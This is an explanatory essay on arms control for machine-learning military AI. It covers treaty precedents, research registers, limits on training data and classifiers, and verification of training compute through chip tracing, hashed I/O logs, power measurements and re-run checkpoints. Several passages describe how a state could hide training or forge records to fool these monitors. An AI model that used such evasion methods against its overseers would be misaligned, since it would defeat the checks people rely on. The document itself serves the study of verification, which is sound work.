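# Can Machine-Learning Military AI Still Be Monitored and Limited During Development or Deployment?

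## Why a learned model escapes the usual methods of arms control

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, test, field or use. Most agreements of the last century concerned objects such as warships, missiles, warheads and mines. Armed forces now put more of a weapon's ability into software, and some of that software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such software can pick out a vehicle in a camera image, or steer a drone into it after the pilot loses the radio link. Security researchers disagree about whether states can limit these weapons and check that their rivals do the same.

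Nico Lueck's *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* (2019), a report for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, reviews the methods used in earlier treaties and concludes that none of them can control a learned model. If he is right, the remaining option is to monitor and limit the model during development or deployment. Development means the research, data collection, training and testing done before a weapon enters service, and deployment means everything after that, including updates and each use in combat.

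### How a learned model works

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted using data. A toy version might have two inputs, the brightness of two spots in an image, and one output, a score that should be 1 when the image shows a tank. The program multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 and starting weights of 0.4 and −0.1, the score is 0.12, which is 0.88 too low. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.444 and about −0.030, and the same image now scores about 0.20. The computer repeats this over a large set of labelled images until the scores are mostly right. What the program has learned is stored in the weights, and no line of its code describes a tank.

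Real models have millions of weights or more, arranged in layers. In Lueck's description of image recognition, the first layer detects edges from differences in brightness, the next corners and contours, and a third whole parts of objects. The output is a set of probabilities, such as 9 per cent for a car, 72 per cent for a person and 19 per cent for an animal. The programmer decides how the system uses these probabilities. A rule such as "attack above 90 per cent" can sit outside the model in ordinary code, where someone can change it by editing one number.

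Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. Training needs far more compute than a single use of the finished model, because it repeats the calculation and the correction over the whole set of examples. Training and use also tend to run on different chips. In *AI Verification*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Matthew Mittelsteadt (2021) points out that an inspector who opens a weapon should look for the chips that run models, because the chips that train them are used in development and don't go into the weapon. Running a finished model can be very cheap. Lueck cites ALPHA, an air-combat program that outflew an experienced US Air Force colonel in a simulator while running on a 35-dollar computer.

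Once training ends, a model's weights are a file. Anyone who has the file can easily copy it, and every copy behaves the same way given the same inputs.

### What counts as good enough verification

Mittelsteadt adopts the United Nations definition of verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Verification is narrower than spying. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States, stresses in *The New START Verification Regime* (2020) that inspectors gather only what a particular treaty requires, whereas an intelligence service wants everything it can get.

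No inspection system catches every cheat, so negotiators had to decide how much detection was enough. The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, a US negotiator who worked on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in the 1980s. Christopher Ford's *FMCT Verification* (2009) quotes Nitze as saying that if the other side breaks the limits in a militarily significant way, monitors must detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". James Baker, as secretary of state, later added that monitors should also be able to spot patterns of marginal violations. A 1985 study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reviewed almost 40 years of arms control and found that only a test like Nitze's could keep a verification system workable.

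The test depends on how large a violation must be to matter and how much time is left to react. Ford shows how much that size can vary. If China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, as was possible in 2009, secret material for another 30 would not have entirely upset the balance. In a country with none, secret material for one or two would matter immediately.

Software makes the second part of Nitze's test harder to meet. A state that wants to break out of a missile treaty has to build missiles, which takes years and is usually noticed. A state that has promised to keep a targeting model off its drones could install one across the fleet with a software update. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, draws this contrast: new software spreads far faster than anyone can build missiles or enrichment plants. Other states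 might have only days of warning, or less. Mittelsteadt argues that a method that falls short of the test can still do some good if it leaves a would-be cheat unsure of getting away with it.

Proposals for checking software often use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalising the h produces 64 characters that begin 185f8db3 and bear no resemblance to the first set. The code is the same length however long the text is. Mittelsteadt ran the whole Book of Genesis, 39,808 words, through the same function and also got 64 characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text.

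An inspector can keep the hash of a weapon's software without keeping any of its secrets, then recalculate it a year later to see whether the software has changed. A matching hash shows that the file is the same, but not how the model behaves. An army that retrains its models every few weeks for innocent reasons would fail the comparison every time.

### The argument by elimination

Lueck's case runs in five steps, three of which rest on an older treaty practice.

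1. The learned model is what multiplies the abilities of new weapons, so limits should bear on the model and not on "autonomy" or on the machine that carries it.
2. Treaties on missiles and bombers limited the carriers of a weapon. That fails here, because the same software can move to another vehicle.
3. The nuclear test ban limits a capability that outsiders can observe. That fails, because an update can add or remove a function.
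4. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions rest on how the weapon operates. That fails, because compiled code and learned weights are both hard to read.
5. What remains is control of development or of deployment.

The three middle steps carry the weight, and they are not equally strong.

### Limits on carriers

Cold War negotiators counted missiles, submarines and bombers because, as Gottemoeller explains, these were large objects that a satellite could see. They limited warheads indirectly. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), each type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads observed in its flight tests. The Soviet SS-18 counted as ten, though by some estimates it could have carried 14 or more. American submarine missiles counted as eight, though some carried no more than four. This crude proxy worked tolerably well because a warhead was not much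 of a threat without a missile.

A learned model is less closely tied to its vehicle. Lueck argues that one model could guide a drone, an underwater vehicle or a rocket with the help of middleware, software that translates between a program and the motors and sensors it controls. If the number of drones were capped, the model could be used in something else. Lueck concedes that hardware is never fully interchangeable, because software and machine have to be fitted to each other. Recent reporting from Ukraine supports the general point. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by the technology outlet AIN with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, lists the ease of moving AI guidance between platforms among its attractions, along with low cost and small size.

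CNAS disputes this conclusion, arguing that states worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI, without having to inspect the inside of any. The INF Treaty is a precedent. It eliminated every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including conventional ones. According to Gottemoeller, it did so because both governments thought it too sensitive to let the other side check which missiles were nuclear.

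Counting vehicles, then, will not isolate the learned model, but limits on vehicles are not necessarily useless. The difficulty is that a ban on the whole class would also take away the remotely piloted drones on which armies now depend. CNAS itself regards military value as the most important influence on whether states want a limit at all. Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes how both Russia and Ukraine have given drones growing priority since 2022. It is hard to imagine either country giving up the whole class to eliminate the drones that run on learned models.

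### Limits on visible capabilities

Some treaties restrict a weapon's observable effects or performance. The nuclear test ban, which has not entered into force, prohibits explosions, which a worldwide network of stations can detect from seismic waves and radioactive particles. Flight tests can likewise reveal a missile's range. The United States watched flight tests of Russia's 9M729 cruise missile and found that it violated the INF Treaty. Gottemoeller adds that inspectors at the gate of Russia's Votkinsk missile plant would have missed the missile because it came from elsewhere.

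A weapon's ability to choose a target may come from a software file, whereas its explosive yield and range come from its physical design. Lueck cites two ordinary examples of changing aircraft through software. The US Air Force gave its F-22 fighters new weapons and better target identification by updating their software, and Israel adapts its F-35s through an open architecture that accepts new applications without changes to the central program. A state could use the same techniques to remove a forbidden function before inspectors arrive and restore it when they leave.

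CNAS agrees about the update problem and judges that inspections will remain a weak form of verification until someone solves it, perhaps by monitoring software continuously or by building functions into hardware. But it also suggests rules about conduct, which Lueck does not consider. States could agree on how uncrewed warships must behave near other ships, and any navy in the area could see whether the warships complied, regardless of how their software produced the behaviour.

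This seems workable where the forbidden act is visible, such as steering too close. It is much less useful for what most worries people about autonomous weapons, which is that they select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. A drone flown by a pilot and a drone flown by a model may follow the same path into the same truck, and an outside observer cannot tell which is which. Lueck's premise holds up well in this case.

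### Bans on a way of working

According to Lueck, states outlawed anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions because they work in a way that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The equivalent for learned models might be a ban on any weapon that decides by itself which person to attack. Enforcing that ban would require establishing how the weapon decides, and Lueck sees two obstacles. The first is that a compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions and discards much of what made it intelligible, though specialists can reconstruct some of it with effort. The second is that the model's weights never had a readable version.

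Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with an earlier arms control success. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, and experts on both sides could check the readings against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI systems. Interpretability research, which tries to translate a model's weights into concepts that people can follow, does not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

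*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports a case from August 2026 in which Ukrainian investigators found a commercial Nvidia computing module in the wreckage, with object-recognition code that was unencrypted and still readable. Lueck's first obstacle is therefore sometimes easier to overcome than it sounds, at least when the makers have been careless or hurried. But the investigators read the code after three people had died, and a state under inspection could encrypt its software. Being able to read the code also does not make the weights readable.

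Mittelsteadt questions whether anyone needs to read the whole system. A drone is a set of subsystems, and an inspector who wants to know whether a human controls the use of force could examine only the part that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. The inspector could then check the rule that a human must give the order without having to interpret the model's unreadable weights. This method would not help with a limit on how well or how lawfully the model itself picks targets.

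The mine ban also reveals an assumption behind all three premises, that a limit must be verifiable to work. The bans on mines and cluster munitions have no formal inspection regime, though members must be open about destroying their stockpiles. CNAS lists other agreements without one, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 protocol against gas, and argues that what matters is whether states can observe each other's compliance by some means. The wider record is mixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recounts that the treaty on conventional forces in Europe had checks much like those of the nuclear treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections on demand, but no member has ever used them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and states have notoriously violated it.

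These precedents probably apply poorly to learned models. Doctors can recognise gas casualties, and a mine stays in the ground where anyone can find it. A strike by a drone that chose its own target may be indistinguishable from a strike by a pilot, unless the wreckage survives well enough for investigators to analyse.

### What the elimination proves

Lueck writes in the summary that the traditional approaches "have been exhausted", but in the concluding chapter only that they "reach their limits". The milder wording fits the evidence better. Lueck shows that carriers, visible functions and modes of operation do not give inspectors a reliable way to identify and restrict the learned model itself. CNAS's examples of banning the whole class of vehicle or regulating conduct count against the stronger claim that no older method can restrain a weapon containing such a model. Lueck and CNAS agree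 that a model's abilities are hard to see from outside and easy to change, but they disagree over whether a treaty has to deal with the model at all.

The argument by elimination is also weaker because its list of options is incomplete. If control of development and deployment proves unenforceable, Lueck's own chapter proposes, as a further fallback, more openness about overall military capabilities and strategies, and more confidence-building measures (steps such as exchanges of information that reduce mistrust without limiting any weapon). CNAS adds restrictions on specialised chips and large-scale computing, which would control the inputs to a model before there is a model to inspect.

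Carrier, capability and mode of operation are properties an inspector might measure, while development and deployment are only stages at which to measure something. Because these two stages cover a weapon's entire life, it is almost trivially true that any remaining control must fall in one or the other. Monitoring at an early stage has worked before, but inspectors had a physical object to examine. For almost 20 years, American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk and watched for banned intermediate-range missiles leaving under cover of permitted ones. Anyone proposing to monitor learned models during development still has to specify what inspectors would examine.

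Lueck acknowledges that this is not settled. On the development side, Lueck mentions a register of military research but names two obstacles. The openness it requires would make the technology easier to copy than earlier weapons were, and military work overlaps so much with civilian AI research that intentions are hard to establish. Banning tests, which helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, would not be effective either, because developers can test a model in simulation without giving off any signal. On the deployment side, Lueck briefly discusses a "glass box", a recorder that would hold hashes of attack records. Its weakness is that the state under suspicion keeps the records and would have to hand them over. Ruling out the three options already examined leaves negotiators with development and deployment to consider next, but it gives no reason to expect that either will work better.

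### What has changed since 2019

Lueck wrote in 2019 that no operational weapon using machine learning was yet known, and expected that AI research would need more years before weapons could act autonomously in the real world. That statement is now clearly out of date. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list AI-enabled military systems from public information up to 2024 and mark more than a dozen as deployed. The list includes Russia's Lancet, a drone that finds a target and crashes into it, and Ukraine's Saker Scout, a small quadcopter. The Lancet reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting, and Russia has used it widely in Ukraine.

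It is less certain how far the machines have taken over the decision to attack. In September 2026 McAuliffe wrote that both armies had deployed drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves in, but that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. The month before, Katola reported on a drone that had chosen its own target, and AIN cites Ukrainian intelligence on Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets. These accounts are compatible if such weapons exist in small numbers alongside a much larger force that still depends on pilots, which seems most likely.

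Lueck's reasoning about carriers, updates and unreadable weights has held up better than the survey of weapons, and Fujimoto and Benz were still making the point about weights in 2026. Preventive arms control means limiting a military technology during research, development or testing, before anyone fields it. It is too late to do that for drones that recognise a target and steer themselves into it, so limits on them now have to deal with weapons that armies already own and keep updating. Limits could still be set during development for later weapons, such as large numbers of drones that search and attack without a pilot, which McAuliffe thinks plausible within the next few years.

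## The case for limits while a system is being developed

Negotiations over a weapon usually begin after armies have bought it. By then the owners have built budgets, units and war plans around it, and the talks are about how many each side may keep. Since the 1990s a group of mostly German peace researchers has argued for preventive arms control instead. Lueck quotes Götz Neuneck and Reinhard Mutz, who wrote in 2000 that this approach aims at "limiting, suspending, or terminating related research and development processes", or at prohibiting the military options that such work would make possible.

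### The argument for acting early

The simplest reason to limit weapons during development is that states do not have to give up weapons that were never built. *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle bei Neuen Technologien* (Petermann, Socher and Wennrich, 1997), a study for the German parliament's technology assessment office, quotes a member of parliament making this point. It adds that past agreements limiting the number of weapons often pushed states towards newer weapons that the agreements did not cover.

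Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler (2015), in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, present the problem as a game between two states, each of which can develop a new weapon or hold back. They rank the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst). A state that arms alone gets 3 and its rival gets 0. If both arm, each gets 1, and if both hold back, each gets 2. Arming is the better choice whatever the rival does, because 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0, so both states end up with 1 when they could have had 2. They can both get 2 if each holds back for as long as the other does. This works for most weapons because development takes years, which gives a state that discovers cheating time to catch up. It works less well for a learned model that a rival can retrain in days. It fails if governments prefer a race to mutual restraint, as Dickow and colleagues thought the leading robotics powers did in 2015.

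Treaties have limited weapons during development before, mostly weapons of mass destruction. The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, points out that the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions ban development as well as deployment and use. The most instructive case is probably the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It let the United States and the Soviet Union keep a small number of land-based interceptors at two sites each, but banned the development, testing and deployment of interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Both countries had been testing interceptors for years when scientists persuaded first the American and then the Soviet government that a race to build them would undermine nuclear deterrence.

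The ABM negotiators also had to deal with technology that had civilian uses, such as radars that could track both warheads and spacecraft. The treaty therefore counted a radar or missile as part of a defence system only if its owner had built and deployed it for that purpose or tested it in that role. Dickow and colleagues recommend such purpose-based definitions for newer technologies because they do not restrict civilian work.

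Altmann acknowledges that preventive limits never significantly slowed the general race for better weapons. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 after the United States withdrew, and warnings about missiles with multiple warheads did not stop either side from building them. Altmann still wants researchers to assess new military technologies early, in four steps. For a drone that recognises targets, they would first ask what the recogniser can detect and how reliably, and then how armies would probably use it, including in ways its makers did not intend. Third, they would check the consequences for existing treaties, the laws of war, military stability, the spread of weapons and the safety of people. If any of these consequences is bad, they would finally work out possible limits, how to verify them and how much civilian activity they would have to cover.

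### A register of military research

Governments cannot assess projects they do not know about. Petermann and colleagues listed an international register of armaments research among their options for the United Nations. Harald Müller, who had commented on their study, then wrote a short report on the idea, *Früherkennung von Rüstungsrisiken in der Ära der "militärisch-technischen Revolution"* (2000), published by the Frankfurt institute that later published Lueck (HSFK in German). Under such a register, states would report military research and development so that others could spot dangerous trends early.

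A register is a modest measure, since it forbids nothing. An entry for a drone's target recogniser might give the project's purpose and budget, the type of camera and the kinds of object it should find. Other governments could then ask questions years before the drone entered service. But a state could leave out the projects that matter most, and a list of titles would not reveal the omission. Petermann and colleagues themselves warn that controls on new technology would lack a foundation without wider habits of openness between armed forces. They also foresee resistance from companies with trade secrets to protect and from three allies, the United States, France and Britain, which treat a technological lead as a core part of their security policy.

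### Four places to set a limit

Inspectors can't learn from a definition or a register what to look at inside an AI project. In 2022 the peace researcher Thomas Reinhold proposed dividing a military AI system into four parts: the training data, the classifiers (the categories that developers train the model to tell apart), the trained model, and the effector (the machine or weapon that acts on the model's output). States could set different limits on each. For example, an army might want an image recogniser for an armed drone under a treaty that allows the recogniser to mark tanks but not people.

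### Training data

The army needs thousands of labelled pictures of tanks from above, including tanks in snow, under netting and half hidden by trees. Reinhold suggests that states collect such data on monitored test ranges. Observers would see tanks driving past a drone's camera and would notice if soldiers were also posing for it in different uniforms and positions. The state would have to declare where, when and with which sensors it films, which objects it labels, and who supplies any other images.

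Inspectors would need to be present at the range and have the right to examine images drawn at random from the finished set. If 1 per cent of the images carried a forbidden label, a random draw of 300 would have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, of including at least one. If only one image in a thousand carried such a label, the probability would fall to 26 per cent. These figures do not account for images that the state keeps in a separate, undeclared set. Retraining the model to check whether the declared data produced it might address this problem, but that method falls under the monitoring of computers.

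A limit on training data has to apply to the labels, not to whether the pictures include people. A recogniser trained without pictures of people might mistake someone standing beside a barn for part of a tank. To learn not to target people, it needs many pictures in which people appear but are not labelled as targets.

Test ranges also matter less to an army at war, because it can collect training data in combat. Lueck describes an experiment in which Nvidia trained a model to drive using only footage from the front of a car and human drivers' steering. Piloted attack drones could similarly record video, the pilot's steering and the pilot's chosen target on every flight. If pilots attack soldiers, which a limit on the recogniser does not forbid, the army collects the forbidden training data as a by-product.

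Reinhold's other measure for data is a set of rules for the companies that supply it, which might have to keep records of their customers, for example, or refuse to label certain categories. In a 2026 analysis of export controls for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann gives a reason this could work. Raw images reveal little about their purpose, but selecting and labelling them usually shows what the buyer wants the model to do. Brockmann adds that many arms producers build or commission their own data sets. This makes the military purpose easier to establish, but it also means that rules for commercial suppliers would miss producers who label data in-house.

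### Classifiers

Limits on the categories a system may use are the most distinctive part of Reinhold's scheme. A system might be allowed to recognise a person but not to judge whether that person is a combatant, so a human would still have to make that judgement. The state would declare its list of categories and its instructions for the people who label images. Inspectors would need access to the label files and the model's outputs, normally one for each category.

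For the tank recogniser, negotiators could write the limit in two ways. A strict version would allow only "tank" and "other". A looser one would also allow "person", provided the drone uses it to hold fire when someone is close to the tank. The looser version protects bystanders better but is harder to enforce, because ordinary code outside the model decides whether a high score for "person" stops or starts an attack.

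The list of categories is also easy to get around. If a model has permitted outputs for "person" and "rifle", one more line of ordinary code can treat the combination as a combatant. An output that the state calls "tank" might also be triggered by lorries, and inspectors would discover this only by testing the model on images. Some models learn without any labels. Lueck gives the example of a program that sorts satellite pictures into land, sea and cloud by finding similarities. Such a model could separate soldiers from civilians without either word appearing on a declaration.

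A limit on categories would still give inspectors a clear rule to apply, and it would require the developer to write down what the system is for. On its own, it would mostly restrain a state that already intended to comply.

### Trained models

Reinhold proposes controlling trade in the model, as governments already do with other military goods. Existing rules partly do this. Under the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control forum of about 40 states, software can need a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. Technical information can need one if the item requires it to reach the controlled level of performance. A recogniser trained on an army's own pictures of tanks, for use in a controlled drone, would probably be covered. According to SIPRI's analysis, the general learning algorithm behind it would not be, because it has too many other uses.

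The exporter would have to declare what the model does, what data went into it and who will use it. Officials would need access to company records, and they might need digital forensics to prove a violation because models cross borders as files. Brockmann notes that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

The rules have wide exemptions and generally leave out software and information that anyone can obtain freely. An exporter usually needs a licence for an unlisted model only when it is destined for weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. SIPRI suggests adding list entries for sensitive uses and naming the end uses that should trigger a licence, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament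 research institute, had already judged controls on algorithms hard to enforce and offered controls on specific applications or on AI chips as alternatives.

Even perfect trade controls would only slow the spread of the tank recogniser to other countries, and they would not stop the army that owns it from adding people to the list of targets.

### Effectors

Here the thing to be limited is again a physical weapon, and Reinhold would extend existing weapons treaties. An agreement that already limits a type of weapon could add conditions for versions controlled by a learned model. In the example, the treaty might allow the recogniser to draw a box around a tank on the pilot's screen but forbid any connection from the recogniser to the weapon release. The state would declare the types of drone, their munitions and the functions the model controls. Inspectors would need to examine the aircraft,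 including the wiring and software between the recogniser and the release.

Dickow and colleagues propose a related method for robots in general. Negotiators would draw up criteria such as the type and number of weapons, the number of autonomous functions, the degree of human control and the range of sensors, and would ban any system whose combined score was too high. An unarmed drone that recognises people could pass, as could an armed drone under close human control, but an armed drone that recognised people and needed no human decision would fail. Inspections could be stricter for more dangerous classes and lighter for others. Dickow and colleagues accept that this would not fully solve verification, because autonomous functions remain software.

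A smaller step would build on existing law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states could agree to include AI tools that support military decisions in these reviews. A review can begin during development, but each state conducts its own and does not have to disclose the result. An army could use one to hold its tank recogniser to the agreed limit, but its rivals would have to trust that it had done so.

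### Secrets, civilian research and late changes

Lueck's objection that openness would help rivals copy the technology is serious for only some of this information. A rival would gain very little from learning that the drone recognises tracked vehicles and has no category for people. If it obtained the weights, however, it would have the recogniser itself, and the labelled images would save it much of the work of building one. The state could lodge hashes of the data and weights instead of the files themselves, but the safest declarations to make are also the hardest for inspectors to check without seeing more. Dickow and colleagues observe that inspections of research invite suspicion of spying in any case.

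The overlap with civilian research is harder to deal with. Petermann and colleagues found in 1997 that nearly all civilian technologies had military relevance, and that it was often extremely difficult to tell when and where civilian and military development diverged. The CNTR, a research group supported by the German Foreign Office, similarly said in 2024 that disruptive military uses are usually difficult to anticipate in basic research. A purpose-based definition like that of the ABM Treaty deals with part of this problem. It would cover tens of thousands of aerial pictures labelled by type of tank, because their purpose is obvious, but it would not cover a general image recogniser until someone adapted it for a weapon.

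That adaptation can come late and require very little training. Suppose the tank recogniser has ten million weights, and its last layer receives 512 intermediate values that describe shapes and textures. Each category needs one weight for each of those values, plus one constant. To add "person", a technician has to train only 513 new numbers, about 0.005 per cent of the total, and can leave the rest unchanged. This works only if the intermediate values already help to distinguish people from their surroundings, which is very likely in a recogniser that has learned not to identify people as targets.

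The army could follow every rule until the drone entered service, then retrain it to recognise people, the forbidden category. Negotiators could require the state to declare each retraining as new development, but an army at war may retrain every few weeks. Retraining would still require good examples of people as a drone sees them, so limits on data might delay the new category or make it less reliable, which is a real benefit but a much smaller one than the word "preventive" suggests.

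### The spread of general models

Reinhold's scheme fits best when a military developer builds a small model for one task from its own data. In 2022 that was a reasonable assumption for target recognition, and SIPRI's finding that many arms producers prepare their own data sets suggests it is still partly true. But the same analysis reports growing military demand for AI models, many of them open source and general-purpose. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter apply the idea of early control to the leading AI companies, whose decisions about designing and releasing models can affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

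General models weaken all the measures except those on the effector. Their training data has no particular military purpose, and export rules generally exempt models that anyone can download. Some image models have no fixed list of categories to declare, because the user types a description and the model marks whatever matches it. An army could turn such a model into a working tank finder with little or no further training.

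For weapons built this way, limits during development would have to apply to that last round of training and to the code that connects the model to the weapon. A few people could do both jobs in a workshop with a computer and a folder of drone footage, so the work would be far easier for a state to hide than a missile factory.

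## The case for monitoring the computers that train the model

Training a very large model takes industrial-scale computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A leading AI chip of the time could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers commonly got around half that in practice. At that rate, a single chip would have needed more than 600 years to train such a system, and 2,500 chips would have needed about three months.

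A developer has to buy the chips that train a model, house them, power them and cool them. Outsiders can observe each of these steps to some degree, through customs records, electricity use and infrared satellite images. The other ingredients of a model are harder to monitor, because data and code take up almost no space and electricity has many other uses. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore start by counting chips.

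### From declaration to record

Two reports from 2025 describe how a full monitoring system might work: *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the American research institute RAND and four co-authors, and the Oxford-led *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four checks. Inspectors must establish that the declared computing happened as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A state that wants to cheat will target whichever check is weakest.

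Suppose a state has agreed to limits on the models it trains in a data centre with 10,000 chips. It first declares the chips, their location and the work they do, including the training code, data and weights. The sensitive part of the declaration goes into a protected computer, so the inspectors never hold it.

Inspectors could then confirm the declaration by tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre and eventually to destruction. They could also check the building for hidden rooms during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a test of whether a chip is as idle as its owner claims. Inspectors give the chip a large calculation with a time limit that a smaller or distant machine would struggle to meet. To find data centres that the state never declared,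 inspectors would have to rely on satellites, suppliers' records and informers.

Next, the inspectors need a record of what the chips compute. The chips could sign a log of every program they run, but the inspectors would have to trust hardware that the state controls and may have made.

A second option is to monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would hash everything passing over every link between the data centre and the outside world. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and an optical splitter would let the state check that nothing else was sent to them. Later, the inspectors could pick hashes at random and require the state to produce the matching data inside a protected facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 such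 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of catching at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret training out of the building, but it would not prevent the training itself. It protects less well against the removal of small models, whose weights are much easier to smuggle through a gap in the monitoring than those of a large model. A target recogniser with ten million weights, for example, fits into 20 megabytes.

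The third option is to measure the chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip. A detection program learned to recognize the declared work (idling and running a finished model) without seeing any examples of training. Kimpson then hid 188 bouts of training in a day of declared work. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, the 10,000 chips in the example would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

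The method also depends on an honest initial recording, which inspectors have to make on the state's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour recording that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and showed no sign of a fault. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to the detector. Kimpson also summarises two earlier studies from 2026, which taught programs to recognise training in general with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. When the operator mixed a light form of training with other work, detection fell as low as 43 per cent in one study and 48 per cent in the other, although a second test in the latter study raised it to at least 98 per cent.

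### Making the sums add up

Even with good records, the inspectors must check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the state declares one training run of 10²⁵ operations. If the chips worked at half their maximum speed, each did 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run used about 5.6 million chip-hours and the state would have to explain the other 1.6 million.

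If the chips ran at only 40 per cent of their maximum speed, however, the same run used 6.9 million chip-hours, which accounts for almost all of the data centre's work. An error of ten percentage points in the assumed efficiency therefore determines whether nearly a quarter of that work appears to be missing. Baker and colleagues report that efficiency can range from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the task and how well engineers have tuned it. They suggest comparing the run with similar known ones and modelling the chips in more detail, but expect sizeable errors to remain. Such errors may be tolerable for a limit on the largest models, but they make the method useless for detecting a target recogniser, because the uncertain quarter amounts to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than a small image model needs.

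Some of the chip-hours will have gone into running finished models, and inspectors can check that work by repeating it too. In tests reported in *DiFR* (2025), this check reliably caught operators who ran a cruder, compressed version of the declared model. It sometimes missed small changes in settings when honest operators used different kinds of equipment.

### Re-running the training

The last steps establish whether the declared training took place. During training, the state regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume from that point. It hashes each checkpoint, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it gives to the inspectors. If there were 1,024 checkpoints, the state could later prove that any one of them belonged to the set by handing it over with ten hashes.

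The inspectors choose which stretches of training to examine only after the state has committed to the code, so the state can't repair a forged stretch after learning that they have picked it. For each stretch, they load the starting checkpoint into a trusted computer, continue the training on the declared data and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. The inspectors would control the trusted computer, while the state would guard the room and make sure that little more than a verdict leaves it.

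Reinhold's simpler version of this idea was to retrain the model on the declared data and compare the result with the model that the state submitted. This would detect the secret folder of images that spot checks on a data set would miss. If the state had trained its tank recogniser on extra pictures labelled "person", retraining on the declared pictures alone would not reproduce the weights. But nobody will repeat a training run that occupied 2,500 chips for three months.

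In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed keeping records of training runs of that size. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or just its hash, and inspectors would check the claimed training history against these records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of such logging as medium and puts it one to five years away. According to the paper, re-running parts of a training run in a mutually trusted data centre could verify practically all of the run's properties, including the data and the structure of the model.

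A matching re-run shows that the record is consistent, but a state might be able to invent a consistent record for training that never took place. It could, for example, write "training" code that copies finished weights out of a file disguised as data. Baker and colleagues list several defences. Inspectors could require random starting weights and a random data order, which makes it hard to rig either to produce a chosen result. They could also check each checkpoint for traces of the data just processed, because models tend to retain recent examples best. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear which combination would rule out every forgery.

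### How many forgeries get through

*SciCheck* (2026) quantifies how well random checks detect skipped training. In its experiments, a forger skipped a share *s* of the training and submitted the same checkpoint as the start and end of each skipped stretch. Re-running such a stretch changes the weights, so the forgery fails if the inspectors pick one. If they pick *k* stretches at random, the forger's chance of passing is at most (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With ten picks, that limit is 35 per cent when a tenth of the run is fake, 3 per cent when three tenths are fake and 0.1 per cent when half is.

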